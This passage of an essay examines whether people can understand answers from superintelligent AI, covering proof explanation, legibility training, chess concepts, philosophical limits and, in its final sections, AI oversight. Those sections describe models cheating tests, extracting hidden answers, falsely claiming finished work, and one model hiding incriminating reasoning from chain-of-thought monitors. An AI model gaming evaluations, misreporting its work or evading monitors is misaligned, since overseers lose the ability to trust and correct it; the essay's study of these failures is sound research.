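Calegari's defence works well for the Riemann Hypothesis, which was a single result that many people wanted, in a form they could check within days. The release let others start on it at once. The defence works less well for the papers OpenAI published on 6 October. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. It soon retracted three because of an elementary error and amended several others. OpenAI said it had formalised about 300 of the main results. A senior colleague of Lee's tried to read the paper on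 one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

Lee asks who should make sense of such papers. If two specialists spent only two weeks on each, the 722 papers would take about 55 years of one person's time. Lei and Ren published their account of a single paper over about two months. Most of the October papers will probably go unread unless someone needs the result, and that person will often be satisfied to know it is true.

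It therefore seems reasonable for authors to publish a proof they can't explain if they say so plainly, others can check the proof, and it is important enough that someone will want to explain it. Alpöge's release met these conditions, but many of OpenAI's papers probably don't meet the last one.

### Training a model to write clearly

If people can't rewrite every answer, the system might learn to write clearer ones. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 on grade-school arithmetic problems. They first found that training a model only to get the right result made its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as judging those of a less heavily trained model.

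They then trained a large model, the prover, against a smaller one, the verifier. Each round went like this:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, from examples whose answers the researchers know.
2. In its "helpful" role, the prover earns a reward for solutions that are correct and that the verifier accepts.
3. In its "sneaky" role, the prover earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and that the verifier accepts.
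4. The next verifier trains on both kinds, so it learns to catch the latest tricks.

The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to judge. The second result matters most because no people took part in the training, so it suggests that a weaker model can partly stand in for a human reader.

The method had two drawbacks. A prover trained only for correctness still solved more problems, and people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The training had therefore produced a model that was good at misleading people as well as one that wrote clearly. The researchers could tell the two apart only because they knew the right answers, and Wen and colleagues' remedy had the same limit.

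One could avoid the first drawback by having one model find the solution and another rewrite it for a weaker reader. But the second model may produce a clear, correct argument that isn't the one the first model used, a problem Bastounis and colleagues found when AI systems rewrote proofs in Lean.

A solution that is easy to check can still be hard to understand. A verifier could easily check the algebraic proof about sums of two squares, because it is one line long and every symbol is familiar. Training of this kind would therefore reward it at least as much as the proof with Gaussian integers. To favour the second proof, the reward would have to depend on what a reader can do after reading it.

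### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

In a chess study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues set out to find ideas in AlphaZero's play that people didn't have, and to teach them to people. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became much stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games.

The researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. They compared the moves AlphaZero planned to play with weaker alternatives it had considered, and looked for a direction that separated the two. Most of the directions they found were useless for teaching, so they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed a concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in new positions. They also compared AlphaZero's games with games between strong human players and discarded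 concepts that already appeared in the human games.

Four leading grandmasters then took a three-part test. They first solved positions from several concepts unaided, then saw positions from the same concepts together with AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new positions unaided. All four scored higher in the last part than in the first, by between 6 and 42 percentage points.

The experiment had only four participants and no control group, and each participant saw only a small number of positions. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from getting used to the kind of moves AlphaZero plays. The researchers had also removed every concept that the student program couldn't learn, so the result applies to the AlphaZero concepts that are easiest to teach.

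The four grandmasters learned from examples alone, because nobody had a description of the concept to give them. On Avigad's account, they gained some understanding, since they could do something new in positions they hadn't seen. But a player who can find the right move and can't explain it can't easily teach the idea to a weaker player or say when it stops working. The grandmasters had also spent their lives learning to see patterns in chess positions, and most people who question a superintelligent system will have no such training in the subject they ask about.

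### Words for concepts people lack

If people had a word for what AlphaZero does in such positions, they could ask about it and argue over where it applies. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people need new words to understand AI systems, because the systems categorize the world differently and readers interpret existing words in terms of familiar ideas. A useful word also has to be at the right level of detail, since nobody can think with a list of ten thousand numbers, even if it describes a system's activity exactly.

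Researchers have shown how to add a word to a language model. A model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers gave the new word its own list and adjusted only those numbers until the model responded to the word as they wanted. One of their words controlled the length of answers, and another made the answers more varied.

Hewitt and others later asked models to describe the new words in ordinary English. A description may sound good without being accurate, so they tested each one by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. If the description is accurate, the model should behave as it does with the word itself. One model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that the researchers had trained to mean one-sentence answers. Asking for "lack" answers did make the answers shorter, so a definition can work for a model even when people would see no connection.

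In these experiments, people chose a concept they already had and taught the model a word for it. Learning a new concept from a model is harder, because the reader has to learn both the word and what it refers to. When Casimir Funk coined "vitamine", he could point to patients and chickens that recovered on a changed diet. Readers can understand "cone" in Lei and Ren's papers because the papers show where the limit on the ripples comes from. A word from a superintelligent system would need similar support, with examples of where it applies and where it doesn't.

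### What a simpler explanation leaves out

Any explanation short enough to follow omits something, so readers need to be able to tell where it stops being reliable. Lei and Ren, for example, invented a simpler model for the centre of the swirl. Their proof needs a certain measure of the swirl's instability to be greater than 2. In the simple model, it is above 3 at the edge of the central region, but for the full equations they can guarantee only that it is at least 2.5. The simple model suggests a larger margin than they can guarantee, but they also state the 2.5 figure, which is still large enough for the proof.

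The gap is harder to state as exactly outside mathematics. For example, a system might use forty facts about each patient to recommend doses of a drug, but explain its advice to doctors with a rule that uses only weight, age and kidney function. If the rule gives the recommended dose for 920 patients out of 1,000, a doctor who has learned it can explain why most doses differ and predict how the dose will change if a patient loses weight. But she will be confident and wrong about the other 80 patients, and she can't tell which ones they are.

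Knowing what the 80 patients have in common is more useful to her than the 92% figure. If 60 of them take a second drug that slows the breakdown of the first, she can add one exception and the rule will cover 980 patients. If each of the 80 is unusual in a different way, no short rule will cover them. In that case, the system should tell her which patients the rule doesn't fit, even if it can't explain their doses.

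An explanation can also match the system's answers without giving its reasons. A doctor's rule might base the dose on age, for example, while the system ignores age and relies on blood tests that tend to change with it. The rule would then fail for a fit 80-year-old whose blood tests look like a younger person's. The doctor can check this by asking the system what dose it recommends for two imaginary patients who differ only in age. If the dose is the same for both, the rule gives the wrong reason.

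### Testing whether a reader has understood

Readers are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how these things worked. A better way to test whether a reader understands an answer is to ask her to do something she couldn't do from memory.

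The most direct test of understanding is to ask about new cases. Someone who understands the proof with Gaussian integers should be able to say that products of numbers of the form *a*² + 3*b*² have the same form. The tester needs to choose cases that the explanation didn't mention, and should include some where the rule fails, such as sums of three squares, so that a reader can't get full marks by always saying that the rule holds.

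A prediction is more demanding because the reader has to make it before she sees the result. For example, she could predict how many ways 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 can be written as a sum of two squares. Each of the three primes is the product of a Gaussian integer and its conjugate, and choosing one from each pair gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Swapping all three choices at once only changes a sign in the result, so there should be 4 ways. The four are 33² + 4², 32² + 9², 31² + 12² and 24² + 23². Somebody who knows only the algebraic formula could find these by trial but would have little reason to expect four.

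The third test is to plant an error and see whether the reader finds it. If the tester changes a plus to a minus in the algebraic proof, the reader can catch it by trying a few numbers, which shows only that she can check arithmetic. It is better to plant a wrong idea, such as the claim that the second proof also works for three squares, using numbers of the form *a* + *bi* + *cj*. A reader who has understood the proof will ask what *i* times *j* is. For the proof to work, the product must be another number of the same form, but no such choice makes the norms multiply correctly.

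A reader can score well on a short test by luck. If half of 20 explanations contain a planted error and she guesses on each one, she will get at least 15 right about 2% of the time. It also helps to give the same questions to people who saw only the answer, since a clever reader may not have needed the explanation. The grandmasters' study would have been more convincing with such a group.

All these tests need someone who knows the right answers. In mathematics, a tester can often use Lean to check whether a reader's prediction is true, even if the tester couldn't have made it. For a drug or a bridge, the tester may have to rely on the system that wrote the explanation, or wait to see what happens. If developers train a system to raise readers' scores, it may learn to teach only what the test covers, so testers have to keep writing new questions.

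We could test whether a reader understands the Navier–Stokes proof by asking what would happen if the push that the swirl needs were well outside the cone. A reader who remembers only that ripples cancel the infinite force might answer that the main ripples would have to be higher. One who has followed the argument will say that no height would work, because the square of at least one height would have to be negative.

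## Whether some answers are beyond human understanding

A reader who fails one of these tests may just need more time or a better explanation. But some philosophers and computer scientists believe there are true answers nobody could ever explain to her. A superintelligent system might find one of them, and people could at best learn that it was true.

### The wrong kind of mind

Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), argues that there are concepts people can't form either. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. The theory may still be true, and another kind of mind may find it easy. A person can be closed to an answer and still see that there is a question, which would leave her permanently in Bromberger's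 b-predicament.

McGinn's example is how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, and argues that people can't reach the concept of this property through introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection shows a person her experiences, but not how they depend on her brain. When she looks at a brain, she sees things arranged in space, and McGinn thinks nothing of that sort could explain why there is any experience at all. Scientists can also infer things they can't see, for instance by picturing molecules as very small versions of ordinary objects. McGinn expects this to fail too, because explaining what they see in a brain only ever requires more physical properties.

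McGinn says that more intelligence of the same sort wouldn't help people solve the mind-body problem. Descendants with much larger frontal lobes would still be stumped if they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, in the London Review of Books, suggests that people may be "smart in the wrong way". A mind that thought about brains as people think about numbers might solve the problem easily, and an AI system might have such a mind. McGinn thinks the mystery would disappear if God gave people the missing concept, but he doesn't believe that anyone could receive it.

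*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) objects that McGinn confuses having a true theory of something with finding that theory intuitive. In quantum mechanics a particle can be in two places at once, which may never seem natural to anyone, yet physicists have the equations and use them successfully. People could likewise have a true theory of consciousness without finding it intuitive, and McGinn's evidence, which is mostly about how baffling the problem feels, doesn't show otherwise.

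I'd put the quantum case more strongly, since physicists can also say which parts of the theory matter and what would happen if they changed an experiment.

That is understanding, even without a feeling of having understood. Vlerick and Boudry claim to have shown only that McGinn's argument for a limit fails, not that people can understand everything. McGinn kept to his view. Closer to Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery* quotes him in 2000 calling the link between mind and brain "a mystery that human intelligence will never unravel".

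The linguist Noam Chomsky makes a more general argument in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014). The genes that let people grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he expects that whatever gives minds some abilities also rules out others. Rats can't be trained to run a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, because they lack the concept. Chomsky calls questions within a species' range *problems* and questions outside it *mysteries*. A mystery to rats may be a problem for people, and some other intelligence might find some human mysteries simple.

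Chomsky considers all this a truism, and he is probably right that human minds have some limits. But the argument doesn't show that any particular question lies beyond them. It is also about unaided minds. People can't navigate like ants or bees on their own, yet Chomsky accepts that instruments sometimes let them do as well.

Chomsky's main historical example shows how hard it is to recognise a mystery. In the 17th century, scientists thought they understood something when they could picture it as a machine whose parts push on one another. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, which Newton called an absurdity. According to Chomsky, scientists eventually stopped trying to make the world intelligible in that sense and settled for intelligible theories about it. Someone who learns Newton's theory can work out that the Moon would feel a quarter of the pull at twice the distance, but can't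 explain why masses attract. Einstein later gave a deeper answer, that mass curves space and time, but it probably would not have satisfied someone who wanted a mechanical explanation.

In *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) compares humans to a paramecium, a single-celled organism that can't even conceive of a question. There may be something as far beyond human questions as questions are beyond a paramecium. Human mathematics and science consist of finite strings of symbols, and Wolpert worries that this may reflect the limits of human language more than the nature of reality.

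The worry about symbols applies equally to an AI system on a digital computer, because each of its internal states is a finite string. If reality contains things that no such string can describe, the system can't describe them either. The comparison with a paramecium is a better reason to expect a gap in understanding between the system and its users. But unlike a paramecium, a person can ask what she is missing and get a reply, even if she can't follow it.

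### Complete explanations and partial ones

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Roman Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that there are limits to what AI can explain and what humans can understand. *Unexplainability* means that, for certain decisions, no explanation can be both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. *Incomprehensibility* means that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. Both definitions set a very high standard by requiring complete accuracy.

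One of his arguments compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing information. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give every three-bit string its own shorter version. The same holds at any length. He concludes that some decisions can't have an explanation shorter than the full data and model behind them. But the argument doesn't show that any particular decision is one of these. It also assumes that an explanation must preserve everything relevant to the decision, and people seldom ask for that much.

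Yampolskiy's example is a mortgage system that looks at 100 facts about each applicant. He says an explanation listing all 100 would be useless to the applicant, and one listing only the top two would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed. Whether it is inaccurate depends on how much they contributed. Suppose the system adds up 100 scores and approves a loan if the total is above zero. An applicant gets −40 for missed payments and −25 for existing debts, and none of the other facts can add more than half a point. Together they can add at most 49, so her total can't be higher than −16. An explanation that gives only her missed payments and debts is therefore enough to guarantee the refusal, though it leaves out 98 facts. If each of the others could add a whole point, they could outweigh the first two, and the same explanation would no longer be enough. In a neural network the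 facts interact, which makes such limits harder to work out.

An incomplete explanation can therefore be entirely true. Yampolskiy mentions telling a five-year-old that babies are made when a seed from the father and an egg from the mother join together. This leaves out nearly everything, but the child can build on it later, whereas the story that a stork brings babies is false. Yampolskiy accepts that inaccurate explanations can be comprehensible, but he doesn't distinguish those that leave things out from those that get things wrong. Even if all his arguments are sound, a superintelligent system could still give people true partial explanations of its decisions and tell them where those explanations stop applying.

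He also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof in a given system of axioms. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. However, a computer reaches any decision in a finite number of steps, so a record of how it got there is always possible, even if Gödel's theorem rules out a proof that the decision was *right*.

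### Following every step

The physicist David Deutsch claims that the world is explicable and that humans can explain anything that can be explained, according to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls people "universal explainers" and expects any true AI to be one too. DYEL's *Universal explainers* adds that he accepts that people differ in speed and memory, but not in what they could eventually understand. Fourmilab's review of the book notes that his claim allows for people using tools, including computers.

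Part of the case comes from computer science. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine modeled on a clerk working with pencil and paper, and such a machine can carry out any computation that a modern computer can. So a person with enough paper and time could carry out every step of an AI system's reasoning. But if a model needs a trillion multiplications to produce one token, a person doing one per second would take about 31,700 years to produce that token.

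The obvious reply is that following steps isn't understanding. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding them. A contributor to the discussion of Deutsch's book similarly says that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic, and so to perform any computation, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it and couldn't have worked out a step he forgot.

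A defender of Deutsch can answer that people do more with steps than carry them out. A child who multiplies by rote finds that 25² = 625, 35² = 1,225 and 45² = 2,025. She may notice that each answer ends in 25 and begins with 2 × 3, 3 × 4 or 4 × 5. A little algebra then shows why:

(10*a* + 5)² = 100*a*(*a* + 1) + 25

A person who carries out a computation by following instructions can come to understand something that wasn't in them if she finds a pattern. But being able to carry out any computation doesn't guarantee that every computation has a pattern she can grasp.

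Chomsky objects to Deutsch that an infinite range can still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, for example, but none of them is in Greek. This refutes the argument that nothing is beyond human understanding simply because human explanations could keep improving forever. It doesn't refute the argument from computation, which relies on Turing's result that one machine can do what every other computer does. But that result concerns what a machine can calculate, while Chomsky and McGinn are talking about which concepts a mind can form. Neither side has shown that answering one of these questions answers the other.

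Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, may seem to offer a guarantee. They argue that a superhuman system must be *open-ended*, meaning that it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting the system's *T*th product after seeing the first *t*. The products are learnable if seeing more of them always reduces the expected error:

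E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*

A system's outputs are novel to an observer if, no matter how many the observer has seen, the system always later produces one that is harder to predict. The Go program AlphaGo meets this definition for human observers, because it kept finding strategies that beat human players even as they improved by studying its games.

Learnability is part of the definition of open-endedness, so it can't be evidence that people will be able to learn from every superhuman system. It also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues describe a system that designs aircraft, which an engineering student can learn from and a mouse can't. A superintelligent system might be open-ended to itself while people, like the mouse, can't learn from it. People could also learn to predict a system's products without understanding them, as a student might guess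 the shape of the next wing without knowing why it gives more lift.

### Short statements with enormous proofs

Mathematicians have proved that some limits exist, though they concern proofs rather than minds. Take a formal system *F*, a set of axioms and rules that a computer can use to check proofs, and suppose it is consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic. For any theorem *φ*, let |*φ*| be the number of symbols in its statement and *L*(*φ*) the number in its shortest proof in *F*. Then there is no computable function *f* for which

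*L*(*φ*) ≤ *f*(|*φ*|)

holds for every theorem. However fast *f* grows, some theorem needs a longer proof than *f* allows.

To see why, suppose there were such an *f*. A computer could then determine whether any given statement *φ* has a proof by calculating *f*(|*φ*|) and checking every string of symbols up to that length. In particular, it could check whether "this program eventually stops" has a proof. If the program does stop, *F* can prove it by listing the steps. So if *F* proves only true statements of this kind, a proof exists exactly when the program stops. The computer could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

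A sentence in the style of Gödel shows what such a theorem can look like:

*G*: This sentence has no proof in *F* with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

Let *F* be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let *G* be the sentence "This sentence has no proof in *F* shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." Gödel showed how to express this kind of self-reference in arithmetic. If *G* had a proof that short, *F* could verify the proof and so prove that *G* is false, which would make *F* inconsistent. So if *F* is consistent, *G* is true. *F* can even prove *G* by checking that none of the finitely many shorter strings is a proof of it. But that proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

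The argument that *G* is true took only two sentences. It is much shorter than the proof in *F* because it assumes that *F* is consistent, which another of Gödel's theorems shows *F* can't prove. If mathematicians add "*F* is consistent" as an axiom, the short argument becomes a proof in the new system. Gödel pointed out in 1936 that stronger systems can shorten some proofs enormously. But the new system will have its own version of *G*, and people need a reason to believe the new axiom. A superintelligent system might offer an axiom that cuts a proof from a million pages to one, but the shorter proof isn't a reason to believe the axiom. The false axiom 0 = 1 would shorten the proof too, because every statement follows from it.

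Sometimes a better idea is enough to settle a question, without any new axiom. In 2022 Pavel Kropitz found a Turing machine with only six internal states that runs for more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. No one could list all those steps, but mathematicians know that the machine stops because they worked out rules for what it does over huge numbers of steps at a time.

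The theorem about proof lengths has limited bearing on superintelligent systems. If a proof from *F*'s axioms needs 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, no physical system can write it down, so neither people nor AI systems can use it. *G* is also an artificial sentence, constructed to have no short proof. The answers that a more capable system could prove but people couldn't understand would have proofs short enough for a machine to write but too long for people to follow. The theorem doesn't establish how many interesting questions have such answers.

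### How much one person can read

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis looked like an answer beyond human understanding. Its 17 million lines would take about 197 days to read at one line a second, without rest. The compact version, which appeared five days later, has about 76,000 lines and would take 21 hours at the same rate.

Anyone who judged from the first version that the proof was too long for people would have overestimated the necessary length by a factor of more than 200. The length of a first version only sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof. Showing that no shorter proof exists is much harder. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 symbols, which is too many to check one by one.

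Memory is a tighter limit than reading time. Someone who read a line a second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would get through 288 million lines in a 40-year career but forget most of them. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles. Once her memory is full, she starts to forget the earlier ones, and if she has forgotten what a derivative is, she will get little from an article on the chain rule. Yampolskiy likewise contrasts the seven or so items people can hold in short-term memory with the billions available to a machine.

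People manage long arguments by giving each one a name and then using only its result. Suppose every result in a proof rests on seven others, each of which rests on seven more. After nine levels there are 7⁹, or about 40 million, basic steps, more than the number of lines in Alpöge's proof. A reader could get from the theorem to any one of those steps through nine short arguments, without thinking about more than seven claims at once. She could find out why any part of the proof holds without knowing the whole proof by heart. This depends on each result resting directly on only a few others. A proof in which every step depends on thousands of others would be much harder to follow, even if it were shorter.

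### Understanding shared among many people

Mathematicians already rely on a proof that probably no one person has checked in full, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, much as primes are of whole numbers. According to the theorem, each group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about 100 authors, most of which appeared between the 1950s and the 1980s.

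Specialists can explain the strategy and what each main part contributes, and for the details they turn to whoever knows that part. As a group, they can answer most of the questions one would use to test a single reader. Avigad's view that a community can understand what none of its members does fits this case well, provided somebody also knows how the parts connect. A thousand strangers could each read 17,000 of Alpöge's 17 million lines in under five hours, at a line a second, and the group would understand nothing.

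Daniel Gorenstein, who had organised much of the work on the classification, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. But the part on quasithin groups was unfinished, and most mathematicians who relied on the theorem had no way of noticing. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. A machine-checked proof would be much less likely to have such a gap.

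Shared understanding can also disappear. Several mathematicians have spent decades writing a shorter and more unified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, partly because the people who knew the original were growing old. If a community needs 100 specialists to understand an answer, it has to keep training new ones.

### "Not yet", "not by one person" and "not ever"

When people say that an answer is beyond human understanding, they may mean that nobody understands it yet, that no single person could, or that people never will. These three cases look the same when an answer first arrives, so they are easy to confuse.

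The best evidence that people can eventually understand an answer is that readers are making progress. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof derives its main inequality from thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. If later editions prove more of them in a form people can follow, and more readers can then say what would change in a new case, people just needed more time. A lack of progress is much weaker evidence that an answer is beyond human understanding. Nearly 60 years passed between Kelvin's question about the Sun and Eddington's suggestion of fusion, and for most of that time nobody had the concepts needed to make progress.

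One could test "not by one person" by giving the same questions to individuals and to a group of specialists, with each question drawing on several parts of an answer. If the group does well and the individuals do badly even after years of study, the understanding is shared across the group. If somebody then writes a better summary and the individuals catch up, the right description was "not yet".

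The claim that humans could never understand an answer is the hardest to support. Even if everyone who tried had failed, one person could still understand the answer later and refute the claim. For a formal proof, one could try to show that every proof from the accepted axioms is too long to read, but a new axiom could still allow a shorter one. For a concept, the evidence would have to resemble what Chomsky describes in rats. People would have to practise for years, try every available way of teaching it, and never do better than chance, despite learning other concepts that seem just as hard. The AlphaZero study may have discarded some good candidates for such concepts, because it showed grandmasters only concepts that its student program could learn.

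People can tell why rats fail in a maze based on prime numbers only because people have the concept of a prime number. If people failed to understand an answer because they lacked a concept, only a more capable system could tell why. If that system told them they could never understand the answer, they would have to check that claim too. They could start by rewarding a second system for each reader it taught to understand the answer.

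## Overseeing AI systems whose answers people cannot follow

Suppose developers train a system by rewarding it for each reader it teaches to understand an answer, and they count a reader as taught if she passes a test. The system can then earn the reward by choosing readers who would have passed anyway.

A training grade or an evaluation is in effect a question asked many times. Someone who asks an ill-posed question once gets one unwanted answer and may notice it. But training rewards every unwanted answer that fits the question's wording, which makes more such answers likely.

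### A fault that earns a reward each time

Suppose a programming model is rewarded whenever its program passes the tests. In 1% of attempts, it finds the expected outputs and copies them into the program, which always passes. In the other 99%, it writes a real program, which passes 40% of the time. If each round of training increases the use of each method in proportion to its pass rate, the ratio of copying to real programming grows 2.5 times per round. Copying makes up about half of all attempts after five rounds and 99% after ten. The pass rate rises from 41% to over 99%, just as it would if the model had become an excellent programmer.

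An evaluation can also rest on a false assumption, such as that the task has a solution. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures for impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished.

Testers can use such tasks on purpose. After security incidents involving its models, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules, so testers can see what a model does when it can't succeed honestly.

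### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that the word "completes" was ambiguous.

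METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | What the figure measures | Estimate | 95% interval |
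|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | Tasks the model completes within the rules | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | Tasks it completes, judging only by attempts without cheating | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Tasks it gets a passing score on by any means | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR's standard method, in the first row, gives the same mark to a model that can't do a task and a model that could have done it but cheated, so the result mixes ability with willingness to follow the rules. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. That figure is also weak evidence that a model can do long pieces of work, since finding a hidden answer to a 100-hour task may take minutes.

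METR considered none of the three figures robust. The 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures depend on METR detecting the cheating, because any cheating it missed would count as an honest success. METR also believes the exact wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so two careful testers could get different results from the same model.

Someone who wants to give the model a week of programming needs a figure for work done within the rules, which is different from the figure needed to judge what it could do if it ignored them. METR relied instead on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

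METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become *more* worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A tester who sees only a model's behaviour can't easily tell a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour. METR says that telling them apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems. (It also discloses that OpenAI had to approve its post, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.)

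### Why developers read the model's reasoning

Overseers can look beyond a model's behaviour by reading its *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. METR credits OpenAI for not training its models against this text, since doing so could teach them to conceal their intentions.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why the text a model writes while reasoning can be informative. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process information through a stack of layers from first to last. Results from a late layer can reach an early one only through the text the model has written. If a model has 100 layers and each does one step of a calculation, then 1,000 steps that must be done in order need at least ten passes through the layers, and the model has to write something down at least nine times along the way. The argument does not guarantee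 that a person will understand what the model writes.

In December 2025 OpenAI reported that monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its chain of thought. It also reported that longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates two things a reader needs, legibility and *coverage*. Coverage means that the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. "The patient is old, so I halved the dose" is legible but has poor coverage if the dose also depended on three blood tests.

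### Less to read

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said the findings come largely from such tests and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. It had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, but it concluded that auditors need methods besides reading the chain of thought.

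OpenAI had also changed the architecture, which Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes as letting a model think for longer before it produces each piece of text. In the example with 100 layers, a model that ran through the layers four times per piece of text would fit in 400 steps before producing each piece. It could then do the 1,000-step calculation while writing two intermediate results instead of nine. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

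Later findings suggest the problem isn't limited to one architecture. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Better initial training and some architectural changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve the second. The researchers call both imperfect proxies for monitorability but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor.

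A monitor can even miss more violations when it reads the reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's actions in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't include the number of records or an explanation for the worse performance. The chain of thought may have supplied plausible excuses. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. This is a single result, and other researchers have found cases where the chain of thought helped monitors notice problems, so developers should measure whether it helps a given monitor before they rely on it.

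The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe rewarding a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. If a model answers "yes" half the time, its reasoning is fully informative when it always reveals which answer is coming, and uninformative when it would suit either answer. The method improved monitorability in all three models that earlier training had made harder to monitor. It doesn't use a monitor during training, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. However, reasoning can reveal which answer is coming and still give a false reason for it. Anthropic found in 2025 that models rewarded for following hints to wrong answers often invented justifications for those answers.

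The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers publish tests of monitorability. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) also advises them not to train chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal. Rewarding reasoning that looks good risks the same problem as rewarding answers that people approve of.

### AI systems that do safety research

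Developers could also have AI systems do some AI safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, tested this. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including flattery, deception and giving in to requests disguised to get around safety training. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing and trying training methods, and sharing the results.

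The researchers could score the work because benchmarks for all ten behaviours already existed. For each benchmark they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of the gap. To combine the benchmarks for one behaviour, the researchers used the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* results and takes the *n*th root. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average would be 60%, but its geometric mean would be zero, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark.

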